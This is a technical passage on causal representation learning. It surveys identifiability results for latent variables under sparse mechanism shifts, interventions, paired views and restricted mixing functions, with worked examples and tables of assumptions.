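Schölkopf and colleagues support both ideas with arguments and examples rather than measurements. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) lists about a dozen papers whose reasoning fits the hypothesis, but a method can assume the hypothesis without testing it. One of them, *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022), looks for the causal graph over observed variables in which the fewest conditional distributions change between environments. The hypothesis is also hard to refute because words such as "small" and "usually" allow for an occasional shift that changes everything.

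### Sparse in which variables?

Suppose z₂ = 2·z₁ + e, where z₁ and e are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Now let the variance of z₁ rise to 4. The table shows the same joint distribution factored in both directions.

| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P(z₁) | variance 1 | variance 4 |
| P(z₂ given z₁) | mean 2·z₁, variance 1 | no change |
| P(z₂) | variance 5 | variance 17 |
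| P(z₁ given z₂) | mean 0.4·z₂, variance 0.2 | mean 0.47·z₂, variance 0.24 |

The first two rows give the causal factorization, and only one of them changes. The last two rows factorize the same data from effect to cause, and both change.

The choice of variables matters as much as the direction. In the earlier example with two lamps, one dial might set the total brightness and another the first lamp's share of it. If the variables are the total and the share, turning up the total changes only one mechanism, though it changes the brightness distributions of both lamps. If each lamp has its own control, changing one lamp generally alters both the total and the share. Sparsity therefore favours whichever variables the outside causes act on one at a time. A researcher who uses sparsity to choose the latents assumes that the changes in the data came from causes acting on one latent at a time.

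### The single-cell model

Lopez and colleagues built the hypothesis into their single-cell model, in which each of K perturbations targets an unknown few biological processes (the latents). The model generates a cell's data in four steps:

1. For each perturbation and each process, draw a probability from a Beta(1, K) distribution, whose mean is 1/(K + 1).
2. Use that probability to decide whether the perturbation targets the process.
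3. Draw the activity of each process from a normal distribution with variance 1. Its mean is 0 unless the cell's perturbation targets the process, in which case the mean takes a new value.
4. Pass the activities through a neural network to get the expected frequency of each gene's transcripts, and draw the observed counts around it, allowing for how many transcripts the instrument captured.

With 100 perturbations, each has a prior probability of about 1% of targeting a given process, so under the prior, an average of about one perturbation targets each process. Strong evidence in the data can override this prior. After training, Lopez and colleagues draw an edge from a perturbation to a process wherever the learned probability exceeds 0.5.

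On two large data sets of real gene perturbations, models that use sparse shifts did better than other current methods on a transfer learning task. This is evidence that sparsity is a useful assumption for such data but, as with the brain recordings, weaker evidence that the learned latents are the true ones. Lopez and colleagues used simulated cells to test recovery of the true latents.

The model also has no edges between processes, so it can recover noise terms instead of causal variables, as in the example of the red and green LEDs. Suppose one process drives another according to z₂ = 2·z₁ + e. A drug that raises z₁ by 1 also raises z₂ by 2, so both means change although only one mechanism has. Fitting the model would therefore favor w = z₂ − 2·z₁ over z₂, because w equals e, which the drug doesn't change. Recovering z₂ itself requires a model that allows causal edges and an intervention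 that distinguishes z₂ from w.

### Telling z₂ from its rivals

As in the LED example, a perfect intervention on z₂ rules out the account with z₁, w and no arrow. If the intervention sets z₂ := e′, where e′ is independent of z₁ and has variance 1, then w = e′ − 2·z₁ has a correlation of −0.89 with z₁, and a perfect intervention can't create such a dependence. Counting changed mechanisms would not have distinguished the accounts, because exactly one mechanism changes in each.

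The rival w is one of the candidates u = z₂ + c·z₁, where c can be any number. The true latent z₂ has c = 0, and w has c = −2. The table assumes that z₁ is known and that interventions can remove or weaken a cause's influence but can't add a new cause. It shows which candidates remain possible after each kind of intervention on z₂.

| Intervention on z₂ | u afterwards | Values of c that still fit |
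|---|---|---|
| None | (2 + c)·z₁ + e | Any |
| Perfect: z₂ := e′ | c·z₁ + e′ | 0 only |
| Imperfect: the weight 2 becomes 1 | (1 + c)·z₁ + e | Any except −2 |
| Imperfect: only the variance of e changes | (2 + c)·z₁ + e | Any |

After the change of weight, we can tell from the data that there is an arrow, but not which mixture of z₁ and z₂ is the second latent. After the change of noise, we can't tell either. Both changes are imperfect interventions, so a theorem about them has to specify which kinds it allows.

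### One intervention for each latent

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) covers the case where both the causal relations and the mixing function are linear. Its method compares precision matrices (inverse covariance matrices), to which each mechanism contributes one term. Subtracting the matrix without the intervention from the matrix with it cancels the terms for every mechanism the intervention left alone. The difference has rank 1 if the target has no causes among the latents, and rank 2 otherwise.

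In the example, a semicolon separates the rows of each 2 × 2 matrix. The untreated precision matrix is (5, −2; −2, 1).

| Intervention | Treated minus untreated | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of z₁ falls to 1/4 | (3, 0; 0, 0) | 1 |
| Perfect intervention on z₂, new variance 1 | (−4, 2; 2, 0) | 2 |
| Only the variance of e falls to 1/4 | (12, −6; −6, 3) | 1 |

An injective linear mixing function doesn't change these ranks, so researchers can compute them from the observations. The last row shows why Squires and colleagues exclude interventions that change only the noise. Such an intervention on z₂ looks the same as an intervention on a latent with no causes, such as w.

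The algorithm starts with an environment whose difference has rank 1, and whose target has no causes. It removes that latent's direction from the other differences, looks for one that now has rank 1, and continues until it has ordered all the latents. If every latent is the target of an intervention that changes more than the noise, the algorithm recovers which latents directly or indirectly cause which others. If the interventions are perfect, it also recovers the exact graph and each latent up to order and scale.

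In the worst case, identifying d latents requires d interventions as well as the untreated data, though d − 1 interventions would be enough if the latents were observed directly. If the laboratory perturbs only z₁, for example, w stays independent of z₁ in both environments, so the data still fit the account with no arrow. Perturbing only z₂ reveals the arrow, because the difference has rank 2, but preliminary calculations by Squires and colleagues suggest that it leaves the weights undetermined.

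The ranks can also be used to check sparsity. If a treatment changes two mechanisms, the difference can have rank up to 4, so a rank above 2 is evidence against a single target, assuming the rest of the linear model is right. Squires and colleagues give a statistical test for what the single-target assumption implies. They don't expect every small molecule to disrupt just one mechanism in a cell, and suggest keeping only the selective molecules.

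### Nonlinear mixing

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, keep the linear causal relations and assume normal noise, but allow any smooth, injective mixing function. Covariances of the observations are then no longer informative about the latents in the same simple way, so they compare densities. The Jacobian factor cancels, as in the methods that use labels. If the intervention doesn't shift any means, the log odds of a treated observation against an untreated one are

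−½·zᵀ(Θᵢ − Θ₀)z + a constant,

where Θᵢ and Θ₀ are the precision matrices of the latents with and without intervention i. The matrix in the middle is the one from the table above, with rank at most 2. Buchholz and colleagues prove that one such expression for each latent is enough to determine the mixing function up to an invertible linear map. The argument for linear mixing then does the rest.

The result has proven limits. If every intervention changes only the noise, any causal graph fits the observations. Linear recovery is no longer guaranteed if interventions fix a latent at a constant value, or if nothing is assumed about the noise distribution.

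In simulations with ten latents and 100 observed variables, the method reached an average correlation of 0.98 with the true latents, compared with 0.62 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. On images of two, five and ten balls, the correlations were between 0.87 and 0.94. All these experiments used interventions that shift a latent's mean. The latents are still identifiable without such shifts, but training often fails to find them.

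### Dropping the linear causal model

Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume neither linear mechanisms nor a linear mixing function. For two latents with z₁ → z₂, their proof again begins with a ratio of densities. An intervention on z₁ changes only one mechanism, so the treated density divided by the untreated density is

p̃₁(z₁) / p₁(z₁),

where p̃₁ is the new distribution of z₁. This ratio depends on z₁ alone. In a rival model that correctly matches environments to targets, the same ratio depends on ẑ₁ alone. If the ratio always rises or always falls as z₁ changes, ẑ₁ must be an invertible function of z₁.

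The second latent needs a different argument, because its untreated mechanism involves z₁. Under a perfect intervention, z₂ is independent of z₁ and ẑ₂ is independent of ẑ₁. For every value of z₁, the map from z₂ to ẑ₂ must then turn one fixed distribution into another. On a line, only one smooth increasing map and one smooth decreasing map can do this. The map therefore can't vary with z₁, so ẑ₂ depends only on z₂. This step would fail under an imperfect intervention, because both distributions could then depend on z₁.

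A rival model could also assign the environments to the wrong latents. For two latents, von Kügelgen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the mechanisms are not fine-tuned to one another. For more than two, they require two different perfect interventions on each latent, such as ones that give it different means. The researcher must know which pairs of environments share a target, but not which latent that target is.

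Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, prove that when every intervention has a single target, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets, apart from the names of the latents. Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, show that the researcher doesn't need this knowledge if they have two perfect interventions per latent and data collected without intervention. Their theorem also doesn't require faithfulness, the assumption that influences along different causal paths never cancel exactly.

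Before-and-after data provide more information than separate batches because both observations come from the same case. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) gives an identifiability guarantee for such pairs when neither the causal graph nor the intervention is known.

### What imperfect interventions recover

Imperfect interventions can be more informative when the causal model is nonlinear. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) combines nonlinear causal mechanisms with linear mixing. The method uses the score (the gradient of the log density) and looks for the coordinates in which each intervention changes the fewest entries of the score. The paper assumes that no linear combination of the affected entries hides the change, and shows that this holds for many nonlinear mechanisms, including suitable two-layer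 neural networks. One imperfect intervention on each latent is then enough to recover the whole graph, whereas in the linear model it reveals only which latents are ancestors of which.

A learned latent can still be mixed with its "surrounding parents", the direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. In the chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, z₁ does not directly cause z₃, so z₂ has no surrounding parent and the method can separate it from z₁. But z₃ has no effects, so z₂ automatically counts as its surrounding parent, and the learned z₃ may contain some z₂. This is the same ambiguity as in u = z₂ + c·z₁, but it now occurs only between a latent and its surrounding parents.

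*Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) allows nonlinear mechanisms and polynomial mixing. Later papers disagree about how much it shows can be recovered. Varıcı and colleagues, in their 2024 comparison of earlier results, list full recovery of the graph and the latents, but Ng and colleagues list only the ancestor relations and each latent mixed with its ancestors. Anyone relying on this result should check which assumptions each conclusion requires.

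| Result | Data | Main assumptions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues, perfect | Untreated data and one perfect intervention per latent | Linear mechanisms and mixing | Graph; each latent up to order and scale |
| Squires and colleagues, imperfect | Untreated data and one imperfect intervention per latent | Same; no intervention changes only the noise of a latent that has causes | Ancestor relations |
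| Buchholz and colleagues | Untreated data and one perfect intervention per latent | Linear mechanisms with normal noise; smooth, injective mixing | Graph; each latent up to order and scale |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Two perfect interventions per latent, in known pairs | Smooth densities and invertible mixing; known number of latents; faithfulness | Graph; componentwise recovery |
| Varıcı and colleagues, 2024 | Untreated data and two perfect interventions per latent, pairs unknown | Smooth densities and invertible mixing; sufficiently different interventions | Graph; componentwise recovery |
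| Varici and colleagues, 2023 | Untreated data and one imperfect intervention per latent | Sufficiently nonlinear mechanisms; linear mixing | Graph; latents may mix with surrounding parents |
| *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* | Untreated data and one imperfect intervention per latent | Nonlinear mechanisms; polynomial mixing | Ancestor relations or full recovery, depending on the summary |
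| *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* | Pairs from before and after unknown perfect interventions | Smooth mechanisms and invertible mixing; interventions on every latent | Graph; componentwise recovery |

Every row in the table assumes that the mixing function never changes and that each intervention acts on only one latent, which is the most extreme form of the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

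### General environments

Real environments often violate the single-target assumption. Ng and colleagues point out that several mechanisms may change together, and that common genetic techniques such as RNA interference weaken a gene's normal regulation without removing it. They use "general environments" for settings that allow imperfect interventions, several targets at once, and unknown targets.

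*Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2024) studies what can be recovered from such environments when the mechanisms can have any smooth form. Under the paper's assumptions, if the mechanisms vary enough and the learned graph has as few edges as possible, the data determine the moral graph. This is the causal graph without arrowheads, plus a line between any two latents that directly affect the same latent. For z₁ → z₂ ← z₃, the moral graph is a triangle, which doesn't show which latent is the effect. Each learned latent may then be a mixture of all three.

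Ng and colleagues recover the arrows by assuming that each latent is a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. A latent with no effects appears in the log density only through its own mechanism, as a squared term, so the second derivative with respect to that latent is constant and any further derivative is zero. With enough variation between environments, this pattern identifies such a latent, and its neighbours in the moral graph must be its direct causes. The algorithm then sets that latent aside and repeats the search among the others.

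The result is the full graph, with each latent mixed at most with its surrounding parents. In the triangle example, z₁ and z₃ are now recovered separately, and only the learned z₂ may contain the others. Ng and colleagues also simulated the chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃. The first two learned latents each matched one true latent, while the third also contained some z₂, as the theorem allows.

These weaker assumptions require more environments. For the same chain, the theorem by Zhang and colleagues needs at least 9 and the one by Ng and colleagues at least 14. The result by Buchholz and colleagues needs 4, but three of those must be perfect interventions with single targets. The two approaches also suit different systems. If every mechanism is linear in every environment, the third derivatives are all zero, so the conditions that Ng and colleagues impose can't hold.

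In a 2026 revision, Ng and colleagues described the remaining ambiguity in terms of surrounding parents, replacing a more complicated description. They also withdrew a claim that their result was stronger than one by Jin and Syrgkanis, who had reached the same equivalence class using single-target imperfect interventions in known pairs. The advance is therefore that a different kind of data suffices, and the latents are no better separated than in the earlier result.

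Some questions can be answered without recovering the latents. For example, a laboratory may only want to know which mechanisms differ between healthy and diseased cells. For linear models, *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) aims to detect the shifted latents without first recovering the whole causal graph and the mixing function.

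## Identifying latents from paired views or a restricted mixing function

Without labels or interventions, latents can be identified either from pairs of observations that share some latents or by assuming that the mixing function has a special form. A hospital, for example, can examine the same patient twice, even though it can't intervene on the patient's underlying health to see how a scan changes.

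### Matching two views

Suppose the experimenter at the light tunnel takes two photographs with the same lamp colours, but turns the filters in between. The values of R, G and B are then the same in both images, while α₁ and α₂ differ. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, calls the shared latents "content" and the others "style". An encoder g turns each image into as many numbers as there are content latents (here three), each between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

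E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x̃ are the two images and H is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs fill the cube evenly. Matching alone would not be enough, because an encoder that returns 0.5 for every image matches perfectly.

The proof that this recovers the colours as a block has four steps:

1. The Darmois construction turns R, G and B into three independent uniform numbers. An encoder that computes these achieves a perfect match and the highest possible entropy.
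2. Any other optimal encoder must therefore do both as well.
3. If its output depended on a filter angle, turning the filter would change the output for some pairs and spoil the match. The output can therefore depend only on the colours.
4. A smooth function that spreads three colours evenly over a three-dimensional cube can't merge different colour settings, so it is invertible.

The colours may depend on one another and may influence the filter angles. But every style latent must have some chance of changing, and the researcher must know the number of content latents. In simulations, an encoder with too few outputs learned a mixture of part of the content, and one with too many used the spare outputs for style.

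Contrastive learning, a common way to train image encoders, does nearly the same thing. It pulls the encodings of two views of the same image together and pushes the encodings of different images apart. With many images, pushing the encodings apart approximates the entropy term.

In a simulation with five content and five style latents, the learned block predicted the content with an R² of at least 0.98. When style depended on content, the block also predicted the style with an R² of 0.80. This is compatible with block recovery, because content alone then predicts much of the style, so a high style score doesn't prove that the block encodes anything besides content.

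### When an augmentation changes the wrong latent

Most image collections have only one photograph of each scene, so engineers create a second view by cropping, recolouring or rotating the first. Whatever these alterations, called augmentations, leave unchanged becomes the content, whether or not the user wanted it. Recolouring is therefore a poor choice for someone who wants to judge the ripeness of fruit by its colour, because it leaves colour out of the content.

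Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues tested this on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object. The table shows how well the learned block predicted four latents, measured by accuracy for the kind of object and R² for the rest.

| Augmentation | Kind of object | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crop | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
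| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Small crop and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Colour distortion removed the hues, as expected. Rotating the image also removed most information about position, because it moves any off-centre object. When the researchers rotated only the object and regenerated the image, the R² for position was 0.53.

None of these augmentations changes the kind of object, so by the theorem the encoder should always have kept that information. It did so reliably only when the researchers combined cropping with colour distortion. They suggest that augmentations introduce variation that the original images lack, which gives the encoder other features to match on. They urge particular care in medical imaging, where tissue colour, for example, may be a symptom.

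### Splitting blocks with more views

Two views give a single shared block, but several overlapping views can divide it. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, give the example of an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood sample, each of which reflects part of a patient's health. Their worked example has six latents and four views, each of which misses one latent:

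| View | Latents it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Matching views 1 and 2 recovers the block {1, 2, 3, 5}, and matching views 1 and 3 recovers {1, 2, 3, 4}. The overlap of two recovered blocks can also be recovered, which gives {1, 2, 3}. Matching all four views recovers {1, 2}. Latents 1 and 2 appear in every view, so no overlap can separate them.

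To isolate latent 3, a researcher has to remove {1, 2} from {1, 2, 3}, which requires latent 3 to be independent of the other two. The learned remainder must also be independent of them, so it can differ from latent 3 only by an invertible rescaling. Yao and colleagues state the rule for remainders of any size, but independence is not enough when the remainder contains two or more latents. A learned pair of normal latents could be the true pair rotated by an angle that depends on latent 1, and still be independent of latent 1, as with latents that no action moves.

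In simulations with independent latents, the method recovered the shared blocks almost perfectly and left out the rest. On two sets of images, it scored 0.42 and 0.30 on a measure of disentanglement whose maximum is 1, compared with 0.11 and 0.09 for an earlier method based on autoencoders. Its scores are far from componentwise recovery. Gamella and colleagues later tried the method on images from the light tunnel.

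### Many results as invariances

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, prove a general theorem for cases where some property of a block of latents stays the same across data sets. Exact equality between two views is one such case.

| Data | What stays the same for the block |
|---|---|
| Paired views | Exact values |
| Interventions | The distribution of latents that the intervention does not affect |
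| Time series with actions | The distribution of the next values, given the previous frame |
| Several prediction tasks | The latents that the tasks have in common |

The encoder recovers the block if it preserves this property and keeps all the information about the block, and if the property fails for every smooth function that involves a latent outside the block. Yao and colleagues count 30 existing results as special cases, but they exclude a line of work on interventions that builds on nonlinear ICA with auxiliary variables.

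Identification depends heavily on the condition on functions outside the block. Suppose z₁, z₂ and z₃ are independent, z₁ and z₃ are standard normal, and interventions change only z₂. Rotating (z₁, z₃) by an angle that depends on z₂ again leaves the joint distribution of all three unchanged, so the condition fails and the researcher needs another assumption, such as a limit on the mixing function.

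The framework separates finding variables from finding the causal relations between them. Yao and colleagues simulated data from the chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃ in which z₂ took new values while z₃ kept responding to the old ones. This isn't a valid intervention on the chain, because changing z₂ should affect z₃. But the distributions of z₁ and z₃ stayed the same, and a method designed for interventions recovered them as a block, with an R² of 0.86 for z₁ and 0.87 for z₃, compared with 0.07 for z₂. A method can therefore find variables without a valid intervention, but finding the arrows between them still requires causal assumptions.

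### Orthogonal influences

Researchers who have only one view of each case and no side information can still restrict the mixing function. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the example of a room where several microphones record several speakers. The speakers presumably did not choose their positions to suit one another, so each voice should influence the recordings in its own way.

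The Jacobian of f makes this precise. Its columns show how the observations move when each latent changes slightly, and independent mechanism analysis assumes that these columns are orthogonal (at right angles) everywhere. The following quantity measures departures from orthogonality:

C = average of [ Σᵢ log‖∂f/∂zᵢ‖ − log|det J| ]

The first term is the log volume of a box whose sides have the columns' lengths, and the second is the log volume of the slanted box the columns span. C is zero only if the columns are orthogonal, and rescaling or reordering the latents does not change it.

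If the observed variables are dependent, every Darmois solution has C > 0, so it can't be mistaken for a true mixing function with C = 0. Gresele and colleagues also rule out alternatives that transform the latents to a normal distribution, rotate them, and transform them back. This second result holds only when the true function preserves angles, and it doesn't cover rotations that leave the non-normal latents unchanged except for their order. Neither result fully proves identifiability. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to data with more observed variables than latents.

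Buchholz et al. show that requiring orthogonal columns is a weaker restriction than preserving angles or small distances. Suppose three-dimensional data are distributed the same way in every direction from a centre. Describing them by distance, latitude and longitude gives orthogonal columns, but so does using the same coordinates with the poles moved, and the new latitude then mixes the old latitude and longitude. Buchholz et al. regard such cases as exceptional. They prove that if f is known near the edges of the latents' range, any gradual change to it elsewhere either makes the columns non-orthogonal or alters the data distribution. In 2022 they conjectured full identifiability for typical cases.

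The assumption can also favour the wrong answer. In the two-lamp example, x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂, so the columns are (1, 1) and (0, 1) and C = log √2 ≈ 0.35. For the rival latents that start from sensor 2, C averages about 0.13, so someone who chose the solution with the smaller C would reject the lamps. The argument for orthogonality is that independently chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular, but lamps can only add light, so their effects on overlapping pixels have the same sign.

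### Sparse influences

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, assume instead that each observed variable depends on only some of the latents. For every latent, there must be a set of observed variables that have only that latent in common. If one sensor detects lamps 1 and 2, a second detects lamps 2 and 3, and a third detects lamps 1 and 3, they meet this condition, because each lamp is the only one shared by some pair of sensors.

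If the latents are independent and the Jacobian varies enough, choosing the mixing function in which the observed variables depend on the fewest latents recovers the latents componentwise. This sparsity criterion excludes the Darmois and rotation alternatives because they mix the latents, which adds dependencies. A version for linear mixing also separates normally distributed latents, which ordinary ICA can't do.

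The original two sensors do not meet the condition, because only sensor 2 detects the second lamp, and it also detects the first. The rival model that starts from sensor 2 has three dependencies, as many as the true model, so the two can't be distinguished by counting dependencies. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) notes that the theorem guarantees nothing unless every latent meets the condition, and that the guarantee fails if some latents are dependent or if there are more observed variables than latents. Images are also difficult, because an object that can move anywhere in the picture can affect every pixel.

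### Piecewise-affine and polynomial mixing

Many neural networks compute piecewise-affine functions, which are linear plus a constant within each of many regions. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) combines such a mixing function with latents that follow a mixture of normal distributions. The latents may be dependent, and the number of normal components may be unknown.

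If two such models fit the same data, both functions are affine on some small region, so the two latent densities agree there up to an affine map. The density of a normal mixture is so smooth that its values on any small region determine it everywhere. The two latent distributions therefore agree everywhere up to an affine map. If f is also continuous and injective, f itself is determined up to an affine map.

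A stronger version also removes the linear mixing. It requires the latents to be independent within each component, and it requires two components for which the ratio of variances is different for each latent. The argument is the same as for two labelled time segments, except that the labels are hidden.

Kivva and colleagues show that the result fails if either the mixing function or the distribution of the latents is unrestricted. They also caution that a piecewise-affine network is a tool for estimation and may not describe how the world generates data. Piecewise-affine networks can approximate any smooth function, including the mixing function of a wrong solution, so a model with the wrong latents can fit the data as closely as we like. No finite sample can rule out all such models unless something also limits the network's complexity.

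Polynomials of a fixed degree are more restrictive. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves that the latents can then be recovered up to an affine map if their values fill some open region and the polynomial's coefficient matrix has full column rank. With one latent z and degree two, this rank condition means that z and z² are both weighted sums of the observed variables. In another degree-two model of the same data, with latent ẑ, the observed variables are polynomials in ẑ of degree at most two, so z and z² are too. If z contained an ẑ² term, z² would contain an ẑ⁴ term, so z must equal aẑ + b.

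A polynomial of degree two in two latents has six terms, so the rank condition requires at least six observed variables, and the lamp example has only two sensors. The rival with total t and share s has x₁ = s·t and x₂ = t, which is also a polynomial of degree two.

The remaining linear mixing can be removed if the latents have independent support, meaning that the range of each latent does not depend on the values of the others. The possible combinations then fill a box. Latents such as red and green can still be correlated, as long as every combination of their values sometimes occurs. Most linear maps slant the box, and only those that reorder, rescale or shift the latents keep its sides parallel to the axes. The ranges have to be bounded, because normally distributed latents can take any value and their combinations therefore have no edges.

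### Choosing between the routes

| Restriction | Ambiguity it removes | Evidence against it in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal columns | Darmois solutions; some rotations | Every good fit has C well above zero |
| Structural sparsity | All but order and rescaling | Every good fit has many dependencies |
| Piecewise-affine mixing, normal mixture | Nonlinear mixing | Hard to obtain, because the model can approximate almost any data |
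| Polynomial mixing | Nonlinear mixing | No polynomial of the assumed degree fits |
| Independent support, after affine recovery | Linear mixing | No linear map makes the learned values fill a box |

The checks in the last column can provide evidence against a restriction but can't confirm it. A good fit shows that some permitted function could have produced the data, and the lamp example shows that the true function may be a different one.

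Paired views are usually a safer assumption because the assumption is about how the data were collected. An experimenter can lock the lamp settings, turn the filters and check the lamps with a meter. Augmented images are less certain, but a few images with known latents can show whether the augmentation removed something important.

If only single observations are available, the best reason to restrict the mixing function is knowledge of the instrument. Light from separate lamps adds up at a sensor, which justifies assuming linear mixing there, and ordinary ICA then recovers the lamps. Without such knowledge, collecting a few observations at known settings is worthwhile. For a function with orthogonal columns, the result by Buchholz et al. suggests that the most useful ones have one latent at the end of its range, although they have not proved that these would be enough.

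## Working out what the remaining ambiguity permits

Suppose the lamp is constant and a sensor behind the two polarizing filters records only total brightness. Filter angles of 10° and 40° give the same reading as 20° and 50°, because the brightness depends only on the difference between the angles. We can't work out either angle from the reading, but we can work out what share of the light gets through, because that share is the same for every pair of angles that fits the reading.

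Whichever identifiability theorem applies, the data support a conclusion only if it holds for every member of the equivalence class. *Task-Aware Identifiability* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) states a version of this rule for hidden states, in which observations can settle a question only if the answer is the same for all states that produce the same distribution of observations. If two equally likely states produce identical observations but have different correct answers, every method is wrong half the time.

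Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, apply the test to fitted models. Two laboratories that fit the same model to the same unlimited data may reach different but equivalent solutions. A task is identifiable if both laboratories always get the same result from it. That result is true if the model's assumptions hold, because the real process is then one of the equivalent solutions, but the laboratories' agreement alone doesn't make it true.

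### Finding the maps that are left over

In the notation of the basic model, a rival solution has latents m(z) and mixing function f∘m⁻¹. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that the data leave m open exactly when it passes two checks:

- The model allows f∘m⁻¹ as a mixing function.
- The model allows the distribution of m(z) as a latent distribution.

The result requires injective mixing functions that all have the same set of possible outputs. It also excludes most models of discrete data.

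Factor analysis with uncorrelated normal factors fixes the latent distribution as standard normal. Many maps preserve that distribution, including a rotation whose angle grows with the distance from the origin. But the mixing function must also stay linear, which leaves only ordinary rotations and reflections. Linear ICA doesn't fix the sources' distributions, so it permits doubling a source. Factor analysis rules this out because doubling a factor would raise its variance from 1 to 4.

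An extra environment further constrains the latent distribution, and an extra view further constrains the mixing function. Either may rule out some of the remaining maps or leave them all in place, but it cannot add new ones.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy also show how to remove all the ambiguity. In the earlier example, two normal latents had variance 1 and means of (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) in three segments, and a rotation remained possible because the model could learn any means. If the means are fixed at these values before training, a leftover map must preserve the density of each segment. It must then also preserve the log density of the second segment minus that of the first, which is 2z₁ − 2, so it can't change z₁. Comparing the third segment with the first shows that it can't change z₂ either, so the only map left is the one that changes nothing.

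Fixing the means guarantees that two laboratories get the same latents, but those latents may be wrong. If the true means were (0, 0), (1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, 1.41), a rotated mixing function could produce the same data, and the model would still return coordinates that match the fixed means. The fixed means are therefore only a convention unless the researcher has independent grounds for those values. Xi and Bloem-Reddy say the question of how to choose the fixed distributions is unresolved.

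### Ranking outcomes and gambles

For example, if outcome A has latent values (z₁, z₂) = (2, 1) and outcome B has (1, 3), A ranks higher on z₁. A learned coordinate equal to z₁ + z₂ reverses this ranking, with scores of 3 for A and 4 for B. A coordinate equal to −z₁ also reverses it, with scores of −2 and −1. A coordinate equal to z₁³ preserves it, with scores of 8 and 1.

The cube causes trouble once chance is involved. Compare a sure 2 units of latent 1 with an even chance of 0 or 3:

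| | Sure option | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Latent 1 cubed | 8 | 13.5 |

The sure option has the higher average before cubing and the lower average afterward. Componentwise recovery permits both scales, so the data don't determine which option has more of the latent on average. The same problem arises when comparing group means. If every patient in one group is at 2, and half of another group is at 0 and half at 3, the first group has the higher mean on the original scale (2 versus 1.5) but the lower mean on the cubed scale (8 versus 13.5).

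Some gambles can still be ranked. For example, an even chance of 2 or 4 has a higher average than an even chance of 1 or 3 on any increasing scale, because each result in the first gamble is higher than its counterpart in the second. But ranking all gambles by their averages requires knowing the latent up to a positive factor and a constant, so a goal variable recovered only componentwise would leave some choices under risk undetermined.

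The table assumes we know which learned coordinate corresponds to which latent. The two ranking columns describe what each coordinate shows when read on its own.

| Ambiguity left | Can the concept be decoded? | Are outcomes ranked correctly? | Are gambles ranked correctly? | Does editing one coordinate change one thing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling and permutation | Yes, from one coordinate | Yes, if the sign is known | Yes, if the sign is known | Yes |
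| Componentwise maps | Yes, from one coordinate | Yes, if the direction is known | Not in general | Yes, but equal steps may have unequal effects |
| Linear maps | Yes, from a weighted sum of coordinates | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |
| Blocks | Yes, from the whole block | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general, but other blocks stay the same if they are recovered too |
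| Mixing with causal ancestors (linear) | Yes, together with the ancestors' coordinates | Only for latents without ancestors, if the sign is known | Only for latents without ancestors, if the sign is known | Only for latents without descendants |

Every row has a "yes" in the decoding column, so successful decoding can't show which kind of recovery a method has achieved. A classifier that reads a concept from the learned latents may be using a weighted sum of all of them. *DSReg* (2026) points out that an unknown rotation can make later uses of the representation fail without warning.

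With linear recovery, a few labelled cases can be enough to identify a latent. If the recovered coordinates are ẑ₁ = z₁ + z₂ and ẑ₂ = z₁ − z₂, outcome A becomes (3, 1) and B becomes (4, −2). Half the sum of the coordinates gives the true value of latent 1, which is 2 for A and 1 for B. In general, three noise-free labelled cases are enough to find the two weights and the constant, and the resulting scale ranks both outcomes and gambles correctly. Componentwise recovery needs labels along the whole range of the latent, because the unknown function can bend anywhere. Labels that only show which of two cases has more of the latent never determine how gambles rank.

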